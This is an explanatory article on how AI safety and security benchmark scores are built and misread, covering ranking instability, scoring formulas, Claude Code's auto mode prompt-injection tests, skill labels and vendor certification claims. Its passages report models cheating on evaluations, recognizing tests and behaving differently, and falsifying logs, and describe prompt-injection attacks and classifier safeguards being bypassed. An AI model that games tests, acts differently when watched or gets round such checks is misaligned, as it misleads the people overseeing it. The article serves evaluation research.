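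Swapping parts of the test also changed which models looked safer. The researchers ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) in each version of the test. The ends of the ranking were stable. Google's Gemma-2 always ranked between 11th and 13th, and two of the abliterated models always ranked in the bottom four. The middle was much less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine positions, and two other fine-tuned models moved across six each. A buyer can probably rely on any of these tests to tell a model that refuses reliably from one altered to comply. But a buyer is more likely to be choosing between models in the middle, where the order depends on the test.

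The agreement also varied by type of harm. For each of ten categories, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the models on that category. They compared this with how similarly a single benchmark ranks the models on that category and on its other categories. If "privacy" is one well-defined property, two privacy tests from different benchmarks should agree better than a privacy test and a fraud test from the same benchmark. Four of the ten categories met this condition, none by more than 0.03. For fraud, the correlation was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within a benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. Political campaigning and hate, harassment and violence fell short by similar margins. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory because the categories share only a label across benchmarks.

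The most disputed cases show why the weak categories are weak. When a prompt asks how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information, some scorers penalize any substantive explanation, while others object only to usable, step-by-step instructions. Refusals that go on to explain the topic cause similar disputes. Scorers disagree in these cases about what counts as harm, and a larger sample would not resolve that.

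Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that a safety score depends on the measurement protocol and is not an intrinsic property of a model. Each scorer in their study combines a judge model, instructions, a scale and a threshold, so the results do not show which of these matters most. The four standard chat models are also small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the effects could be larger or smaller for leading commercial models.

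### Always answering "unsafe"

The formula that turns verdicts into a score can also distort it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the four, R-Judge, gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

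F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals π, the share of records that really are unsafe. The formula becomes

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. If 80% of the records were unsafe, the same program would score 0.889.

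The problem also affects comparisons between real models. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognized 97% of the safe records, the best result of any model, but missed many unsafe ones and got an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B labeled almost every record unsafe and recognized only 4% of the safe ones, yet its other published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70 as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, separates the two models clearly, with 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. The program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.50, the same as guessing.

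Wang and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have long known about this property of F1. A developer could still use R-Judge's records and the models' existing answers, and get a more informative ranking by scoring them with balanced accuracy instead of F1.

### Safety or general capability

A high safety score could also reflect a model's general ability more than any caution. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing 20 models' R-Judge results with their scores on two standard exams, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. Whether R-Judge appeared to measure general ability depended on which of its statistics they used. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.62 with GPQA, and balanced accuracy had correlations of 0.71 and 0.49. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognizes as safe, had correlations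 of only 0.16 and 0.07.

AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a model can score better on it by being less capable. The scorer measures how much of the task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, 0.89 out of 1, and one of the lowest GPQA scores. It also came last on R-Judge specificity and second to last on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to prompt injection. Some of its AgentHarm score may come from failed attempts, but the score alone cannot show how much.

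InjecAgent calculates its score from valid outputs only, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% depending on the model. For the model at 38.7%, counting every invalid output as a successful attack would give a score 61 percentage points lower than counting them all as safe.

The benchmarks test different behaviors, so Wang and colleagues do not regard the differences in ranking as a defect in any one of them. They object to using one score as a stand-in for another. Tests of similar behavior should agree, and in one case they did. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97, which is wide) with a separate jailbreak test that also measures compliance with harmful requests. A comparison of InjecAgent with AgentDojo, another test of prompt injection, was inconclusive because only five models had AgentDojo results.

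Small samples can show patterns that aren't real. In the same paper, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing safe behavior and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The study's other correlations deserve similar caution, because the researchers ran each test only once on each model and planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

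### Models that cheat or recognize the test

The models in these experiments had little influence over their scores. More capable agents sometimes look for the answers, and the tester then has to decide how to score a success achieved by cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, according to a July 2026 report in eWeek, a technology news outlet. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range METR considers reliable for the test.

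The same problem affects tests of hacking ability, which developers use to judge how dangerous a model could be. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Adding a strict warning to the instructions cut the average rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. The software around a model can affect its score just as much, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games.

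Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI reported that during one phase of o3's training, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier work had shown that this recognition affected how often o3 misbehaved. Recognition doesn't always improve a score, because the model can be wrong about what the test rewards. For example, it may correctly suspect an alignment test but conclude that the test rewards following instructions, when the right response is to refuse.

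A model's written reasoning does not show everything it has recognized. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, the share of runs with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training phase and release, while misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing the reasoning down. Forkast reports a similar drop measured by the evaluator Apollo Research, in which GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This does not prove that the newer model notices fewer tests.

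A later OpenAI experiment distinguished recognizing a test from having a belief about its purpose. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, comparing their decisions in tests with those in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong belief about the test's purpose.

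That pattern could have other causes, since test tasks and real tasks differ in many ways. So Hsu and Arnesen kept the test the same and changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Giving it the correct objective and giving it an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A tester who removes every hint of a test may therefore miss a more important problem, that the agent may infer the wrong objective from the task.

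In this study the tests made the models look less safe than they were in use, which is the less dangerous error. Other tests may err the other way. OpenAI now directly tracks the gap between test results and behavior in use. It also says, in an account of its safeguards for long-running agents, that evaluations are most useful when their tasks match those in real deployment in kind and length. It built tests from failures it had observed and found that better performance on those tests led to safer behavior in production.

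These experiments vary the test and measure how the score changes. None of them tests how readers interpret the scores, so they cannot show how often people mistake a score for a property of the model alone.

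## The Claude Code test that reported no successful attacks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission for many of these actions. In August 2026, an automated system called auto mode began handling these approvals on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded.

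### The test and its conditions

Auto mode has two layers. Probes scan what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, for instructions meant to hijack it, and add a warning if they find any. A classifier then checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

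Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this setup. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios, so its developers could not tune the product to them. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. The testers used Claude Code version 2.1.205, the latest on July 17, with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. No attack succeeded in 720 runs per model. Against OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar review mode, 42 of 720 attacks succeeded (5.83%).

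Anthropic also disclosed some limits. The attacks were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and not against any of the models tested. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a deployment might have. Anthropic adds in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its review mode the week before, which could change the comparison.

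This is more detail than many research papers give for an attack success rate. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different kinds of attack the 72 scenarios contain or how much effort went into optimizing the attacks, and the text gives no upper bound on the true rate.

### What Anthropic claimed and what others inferred

Anthropic's main claim was that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, many of them probably without reading. Anthropic also warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

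Other statements from the company were bolder. A caption in the same announcement reads "Auto mode protects against prompt injections" and doesn't mention the 72 scenarios. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, zero successes in 720 runs is a descriptive claim, and the caption is close to an evaluative one. The announcement doesn't argue that the scenarios resemble the attacks users will face, which is the step needed to get from the first claim to the second.

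Two Anthropic employees went further. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu as saying in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu then compared the remaining risks with those of an average human reviewer. Thariq Shihipar wrote on Twitter that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out.

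Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts but called the prompt injection results "big claims" and wanted more independent confirmation. The press had been more hopeful about a related result, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder titled its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* but noted that the result held only with auto mode on. None of these statements mentions certification, and the boldest came from inside Anthropic.

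### How much auto mode contributed

The test is weak evidence about how well auto mode stops attacks, because almost none succeeded without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 runs, so at least one of the three resisted every attack without auto mode. A drop from two successes to none could easily be due to chance. The test does show that the models resisted these particular attacks.

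The browser test is more informative. It appears in the Opus 5 system card, a technical report that Anthropic had published about two weeks earlier. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 71 against another model, Mythos 5. With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against either model. Those figures are for Claude Cowork, a different product from Claude Code.

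Other tests of auto mode or its parts did find failures. The table puts them beside the two zeros.

| What was tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with auto mode | Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each | No attack succeeded |
| Claude Cowork with auto mode, running Opus 5 | Attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios | No attack succeeded |
| Opus 5 on coding tasks, with probes but no classifier | An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts succeeded, spread over 4 scenarios |
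| The classifier | Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions | The classifier missed 7%, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it |
| Auto mode against human reviewers | A research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command | Auto mode missed 11% and the testers missed 86.4% |

The results differ so much partly because the tests start at different points. The test in the last row starts with a dangerous command already awaiting approval, while in the first row an attacker must also persuade the model to attempt something dangerous, which the models almost always refused to do. Anthropic warns that the 7% comes from attacks built to find the classifier's weaknesses and is not its miss rate in ordinary use. The zeros also come from a particular set of test attacks and are not success rates for attacks in ordinary use.

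### Two upper bounds for one result

The formula for a clean result gives two very different answers here, depending on what counts as one trial. If all 720 runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%

or about one attack in 240. If each scenario counts as one trial, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

or about one in 25. Both assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of some wider population of attacks.

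The second bound is safer, because ten runs of one scenario tend to have similar results. In the browser test, 3.70% of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, or about 48. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one successful attempt. Only 11 did, so the successes came from a few scenarios that were easy to exploit. Results for Claude Code may cluster by scenario in the same way.

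The larger figure may be somewhat too high, because repeated runs add some information, or too low, if some of the 72 scenarios are near copies of one another. Pooling the three models' 2,160 runs would not help, because all three models faced the same scenarios.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Neither bound covers an attacker who studies the defence before choosing an attack and keeps only what gets past auto mode. Kaur's rule counts each such adaptive campaign as a single trial. Trajectory Labs reused attacks developed against an older model, so the test included no adaptive campaigns against auto mode and gives no bound for this attacker.

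In the system card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and reports that its models have saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time. For the majority of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Nicholas Carlini, one of that paper's main contributors, also contributed to the August announcement.

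To get closer to such an attacker, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade practised on earlier models in 40 coding scenarios, then attacked newer models in the same scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but in 13 of the 40 scenarios at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. Probes reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. These results can't be compared directly with the Trajectory Labs test, because the classifier was off and the attacker had far more attempts.

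Anthropic describes this threat model as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and repeated attempts raise their chance of being caught. This is a reasonable objection to treating 4 in 40 as a forecast, but it has less force for a product that anyone can install, since attackers can practise on their own copy without alerting the intended victim. A later section covers cost-based testing, another approach, used by the research organisation FAR.AI.

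Even Shade was not fully adaptive in this test, because it had learned from earlier models and not from Opus 5. When Anthropic published the system card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

### The later attack and Anthropic's reply

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded in up to 80% of a small number of attempts against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger made three sets of five runs, with three, three and four successes, so the 80% comes from the most successful set. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, given four successes in five runs, is 28% to 99%. Rehberger cautions that the figures are not a general attack success rate. They are still ample evidence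 that the attack can work.

Both this figure and Anthropic's can be accurate, because Trajectory Labs measured an average over 72 scenarios prepared in advance, while Rehberger measured an attack of his own that was not among them. If Trajectory Labs had included it as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in eight of ten runs, the overall attack success rate would have been 8 in 730, or 1.1%. That rate still looks excellent, although an attacker would need only the 73rd scenario to succeed.

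The attack may also fall outside what the test was meant to measure. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions. The attack might still count under a broader definition that includes any content an attacker plants to redirect the system. A developer who reads a 0% prompt injection rate may not ask which definition the testers used.

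Constantin reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behavior was working as designed. Crosley, drawing on Rehberger's account, adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. Its position was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee, and that users who need real protection should rely on operating system isolation and limits on outgoing network traffic.

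That reply is consistent with Anthropic's August warning that auto mode does not eliminate risk. It is harder to reconcile with the caption about protection from prompt injections or with the staff's remarks. Rehberger called the messages mixed. Crosley considers the reply honest but faults the marketing, arguing that Anthropic should never have presented the number "as a property of the product".

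Claude Code's September 1 release narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, but Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. The 720 runs had tested version 2.1.205, and by then Claude Code had reached 2.1.257. On October 22, Anthropic updated its August announcement to say that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic acknowledges in the update that the test data on the same page cover only Claude Code.

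## How scores become pass labels and sales claims

Anthropic's caption turned a test result into a general claim about protection in one step, but more often there are several. A tester averages many results into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a status label, such as Pass. A website then shows the label without its scope, and a seller or buyer treats it as approval. Published documents show each of these steps, but rarely all of them for the same product.

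### SkillTester's three labels

An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an AI agent a new ability. A skill can lead the agent to run commands, read files or send data over the internet, so a malicious one can do serious damage. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) cites an audit by the security company Snyk that found critical security issues in 534 of 3,984 public skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand. Users often choose skills by popularity, which is a poor guide to security. The paper therefore introduces SkillTester, a public service that scores a skill's usefulness and security separately.

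The security score comes from probes, which are staged situations that give a skill the chance to misbehave. Some probes look for unsafe actions, such as running unfiltered commands. Others look for access to files or networks that the skill has no reason to use, or for leaks of sensitive data, such as the keys that programs use to log in to online services. The score for each of these three groups is the percentage of its probes that the skill passes, and the security score S is their unweighted mean:

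S = (s_a + s_p + s_d) / 3

Here s_a is the score for abnormal behavior, s_p for permissions and s_d for sensitive data. A skill that scores 100 gets the label Pass, one that scores from 80 to below 100 gets Caution, and one that scores below 80 gets Risky. The table applies these rules to invented results, with 25 probes in each group.

| Failed probes | s_a, s_p, s_d | Security score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
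| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Pass |
| One, which exposed a harmless file name | 100, 100, 96 | 98.7 | Caution |
| One, which leaked a working login key | 100, 100, 96 | 98.7 | Caution |
| 15, all on sensitive data | 100, 100, 40 | 80 | Caution |
| 18, six in each group | 76, 76, 76 | 76 | Risky |

A skill that exposes a file name gets the same score and label as one that leaks a login key. Wang, Wang and Xu acknowledge that the score doesn't account for severity, and describe it as a summary of how consistently a skill satisfies the checks. Averaging also lets good results in two groups make up for terrible ones in the third. A skill that fails 15 of 25 probes on sensitive data and none in the other groups gets a better label than one that fails six in every group, though a company with customer records to protect should probably worry more about the first skill. SkillTester also reports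 the group scores, so the company could find the score of 40 on sensitive data, but the label doesn't show it. Labeling a skill Risky if it leaks any key would fix the worst of these problems without making the label longer.

Pass is stricter than the other two labels because a single failure rules it out. It therefore means that no probe failed, but it doesn't show how little the probes cover. Even if 75 probes without a failure counted as independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 3.9%. The researchers list several kinds of attack that later versions may cover, including poisoning an agent's memory and insecure communication between agents.

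A table in the SkillTester paper puts "exhaustive certification or formal verification" outside the method's scope, along with monitoring a skill once it is in use. SkillTester follows what the paper calls a user-facing simplicity principle, publishing a few easily understood results instead of a long list of measurements. This is sensible, since hardly anyone would read 75 probe logs. But the published scores and label don't include these exclusions, and someone choosing a skill can see the label without ever opening the paper. People also know the word "pass" from driving tests and vehicle inspections, where it amounts to permission.

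The paper also suggests that the same evaluation could later support "release qualification" and "trust signaling". Both uses are closer to certification than to guidance for developers. A trust signal lets people rely on it without checking the details, so the missing exclusion would matter more if SkillTester's labels became one.

### Labels in skill directories

Some directories of agent skills already display labels like these. skills.sh's *skill-tester* (2026), a page about an unrelated skill with a similar name, has "Pass" and the risk level "SAFE" at the top. According to the analysis below the labels, the skill could run arbitrary commands if someone used it to test a malicious skill. The auditor rated this problem as low in severity, so the label and the analysis do not strictly contradict each other. But "SAFE" is a poor summary because it leaves out this risk, which is especially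 relevant to a tool for testing other people's skills.

agentskill.sh's *Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives another skill a security score of 100/100 and adds that it "passed all security checks". The page does name the basis for this, an automated scan across 12 threat categories on June 12. It also gives September 27 as the date of the latest update, so the score may describe an older version.

ClawHub's *Agent Quality Tester*, a directory page for a tool that scores agents, advises users to treat the result as "a rough heuristic rather than a rigorous safety or quality certification". SkillTester's label lacks this warning, which takes less than a sentence.

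### Cisco's leaderboard and its disclaimer

In a blog post for the networking company Cisco, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley introduced a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how well they resist attacks. Half of a model's score comes from single-message attacks and half from attacks that unfold over a conversation. Cisco calls a score of 85% or more Excellent, 70–84% Good, 50–69% Fair and anything lower Poor. A model that resists every single-message attack but fails to resist 30% of the conversational ones scores 85% and is rated Excellent. As with SkillTester, readers can open the model's entry to see the separate figures.

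The post ends with a disclaimer that the scores are not an endorsement, that users must make their own assessment, and that Cisco "does not guarantee that any evaluated model is safe, secure, or fit" for a particular use. Earlier, the post promotes the leaderboard as a source of "objective security rankings" and "a holistic view of security posture", and recommends it for comparing models before deployment.

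These statements can all be true, because a ranking can help a buyer draw up a shortlist without establishing that the top model is secure. But a buyer who takes "holistic" seriously might think the security question is mostly settled, when according to the disclaimer the buyer still has to answer nearly all of it.

The most useful warning is that Cisco tested the models without the filters and other guardrails companies usually add, so the score does not describe the system a buyer would deploy. Some cloud providers also apply filters that testers cannot switch off. Sambamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that some results may therefore reflect the provider's protections as well as the model's own resistance. This weakens their claim to a consistent baseline. Unlike the legal disclaimer, this information gives a buyer something to act on, for example by testing the complete application.

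### "100%" in the MITRE evaluations

Vendors of ordinary security software have advertised test results for years. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, in which its staff imitate known hacking groups and record what each vendor's product detects or blocks. The 2025 round had 11 participants and imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE (2025) stated that the evaluations "do not rank vendors" and are meant to help organizations find products that fit their needs.

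TechSpective's *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike, one of the participants, announced 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives. The article calls this impressive on its face, but adds that with enough caveats almost every participant can produce a headline about winning. SecurityWeek reports that several companies advertised 100% rates within particular categories without declaring outright victory, which some had done in earlier years.

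A 100% rate can be accurate and still be a poor basis for buying a product. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, written about the 2024 round, explains that vendors may reach 100% by showing only the results that suit them or by switching on settings that no customer could use in practice. In that round, vendors also had a day after the first detection tests to change their configuration and try again. Flagging everything is not obviously good either, because some of the techniques in the test, such as opening a command shell, are things that ordinary staff do all day. A product that raised an alarm each time would produce too many alerts for its users to handle. In 2024 MITRE began to count false alarms and the volume of alerts, which made it harder for vendors to rely on flagging everything.

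The attacks also come from published information about known groups. Forrester's earlier article *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* argues that detecting such an attack should be the minimum expected of a security product. Passing an AI test built from published jailbreaks should likewise be the minimum expected of an AI system.

Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* also accuses other vendors of inventing unofficial measures, such as "Best Signal-to-Noise Ratio!". Cynet took part in the evaluations and competes with these vendors, so it has its own reasons to object, but anyone can check the complaint against the results on MITRE's website.

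The advertising may have made the test less useful to developers. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne stayed out of the 2025 round. Techzine relays a report that they had come to see taking part as more of a publicity exercise than a way to improve their products. If so, buyers lost the chance to compare three large vendors partly because the results had become so useful for marketing.

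### Face recognition and "NIST Validation"

NIST has tested face recognition algorithms since 2000. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test, since renamed and split into two programs, measures how often an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person and how often it matches photos of different people. NIST says the test is meant to help the US government decide where and how to use the technology, and to identify directions for research. In 2020 testimony to Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, Romine explained that developers submit prototypes, which are not necessarily available as mature products.

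None of this is certification. In ISO's terms, NIST determines a characteristic of the algorithm but doesn't attest that it fulfils a requirement. Verihubs, an identity verification company, points out that NIST sets no passing threshold and issues no mark, so "NIST certified" doesn't describe anything NIST awards.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) lets vendors use their results but requires them to add a link to the test's website and a notice that the results "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system, product, service, or company". A tester can therefore require vendors to state a limitation alongside the score, but the vendor's surrounding claims may still draw readers' attention away from it.

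*NIST Validation*, a page on the website of the Japanese technology company NEC, displays its sales claim more prominently than its disclaimer. Under the heading "Third-Party Authenticated", NEC writes that NIST has "validated" its algorithms, while a no-endorsement notice appears in a footnote at the bottom. The results are excellent. NEC reports that in 2022 its algorithm beat 329 entries in searches of police mugshots, failing to find the right person only 0.17% of the time. These numbers would have made a strong advertisement without the word "validated", which suggests that NIST checked the product against a requirement and approved it.

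Innovatrics' *Standards & Certifications* lists NIST's face and fingerprint tests under that heading and likewise states that NIST "validates" the technology. It also says that the software for embedded devices comes in separate versions optimized for each device. This disclosure is helpful because a buyer would need to ask how accurate the version on their device is.

CyberLink, a Taiwanese software company, announced that it "ranks first" among global vendors in a NIST test. It had placed in the top six, and came first only after it excluded several Chinese companies that, in its words, lack free access to global markets. The announcement discloses the exclusion. CyberLink's claim narrows the field of competitors but, unlike NEC's heading, does not misdescribe the kind of test NIST runs.

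Buyers also add to the confusion. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, many public and private contracts treat a NIST evaluation as a minimum expectation or an explicit requirement. A contract can reasonably set a maximum error rate on a relevant NIST test. But NIST has no pass mark, so a vendor with a very bad score can still meet a contract that asks only for a NIST evaluation.

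### The IntelliVision case

A US regulator has acted against a vendor whose claims went beyond its NIST results. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, against a seller of face recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market and advertised "zero gender or racial bias". It had submitted its algorithms to NIST several times. The FTC alleged that the algorithms were not among the 100 best by rate of missed matches as of December 2023, and that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

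The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had not trained its software on millions of faces, as it claimed, but on images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. According to the FTC, the company also lacked enough testing to support its claim that photos and videos could not fool the software. IntelliVision settled. The FTC's final order bars it from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to such tricks unless competent and reliable testing supports them.

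In this case NIST's figures helped expose an exaggeration, which is a good argument for publishing scores even if some vendors misuse them. But the FTC did not accuse IntelliVision of calling a test a certificate, so the case is little help in predicting whether a regulator would object to a heading like "NIST Validation" above accurate results.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Vendors have an obvious motive to overstate a result, but researchers can do it too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, first published in January 2026 and since revised) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. The team classified each by hand according to the risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its measurements to the world, using standards from risk management, safety engineering and measurement theory. They caution that their counts show trends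 and are not precise measurements.

They identify three core limitations, one of which is coverage. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks the designers already knew about, using fixed triggers such as a list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers broadly understand, and only two look for behavior that nobody has foreseen.

Another limitation is how the benchmarks quantify risk. In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a failure with the severity of its consequences. But 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Most benchmarks therefore share SkillTester's inability to tell a leaked key from a harmless slip.

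The remaining limitation is that the score measures safety only indirectly. Designers choose a set of prompts to represent safety, then a number to represent the model's behavior on those prompts. Unlike most real conversations, 143 benchmarks (68%) test the model on one isolated message at a time. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

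Yu and colleagues show how far a score can differ from real exposure. They estimate exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in a collection of real chats. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a rate about seven times as high. Requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common in the chats, so their estimated exposure is about 800 times as high. The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content than its formula produces.

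Two models with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in potential harm, so the score alone does not establish real-world safety. In a demonstration about teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short in 12.5% of scenarios involving a suicide attempt. The researchers estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate depends on rough assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice and is not a count of actual injuries.

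There is less evidence that people nevertheless read it that way. Yu and colleagues find that some papers present observed failure rates as probabilities of unsafe behavior, and they object to language that equates resistance to particular prompts with safety in general. They also warn that strong results can create "a false sense of security", but this is an inference, because they studied benchmarks and not the people who use them. Designers acknowledge uncertainty in 198 of the 210 benchmarks (94%), usually in a disclaimer, but they specify the blind spots of only 72 (34%). Specifying blind spots would be more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model.

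Documents cannot show whether anyone was misled. An airport buying face recognition may employ specialists who read NIST's tables and ignore the vendor's headings. A programmer may read a skill's code before installing it, even if the skill is labeled Pass. Even the FTC's complaint, which alleges deceptive practices, does not identify a customer who believed IntelliVision's claims. Researchers can learn how often people read too much into a label only by studying the people who read it.

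## What readers and benchmark builders take scores to mean

No published experiment appears to have tested how people interpret AI security scores. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who build or use AI benchmarks, and from experiments with labels on AI products, household devices and websites.

### The people who build safety benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry and one in academia. They worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and none specialised in security.

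The developers said that benchmarks should ideally guide development, track progress and allow comparisons between companies, which are all uses of a guidance metric. One also wanted benchmarks to hold model developers accountable, and suggested that governments could use them to put regulations into practice, which is closer to certification. The industry consortium MLCommons had similarly broad aims for an early safety benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) names regulators and companies that build models into products among its intended readers, and says that one of those companies' goals is to reduce the risk of breaking the law. A buyer who thinks a safety score has some bearing on compliance may therefore be reading it much as its builders hoped.

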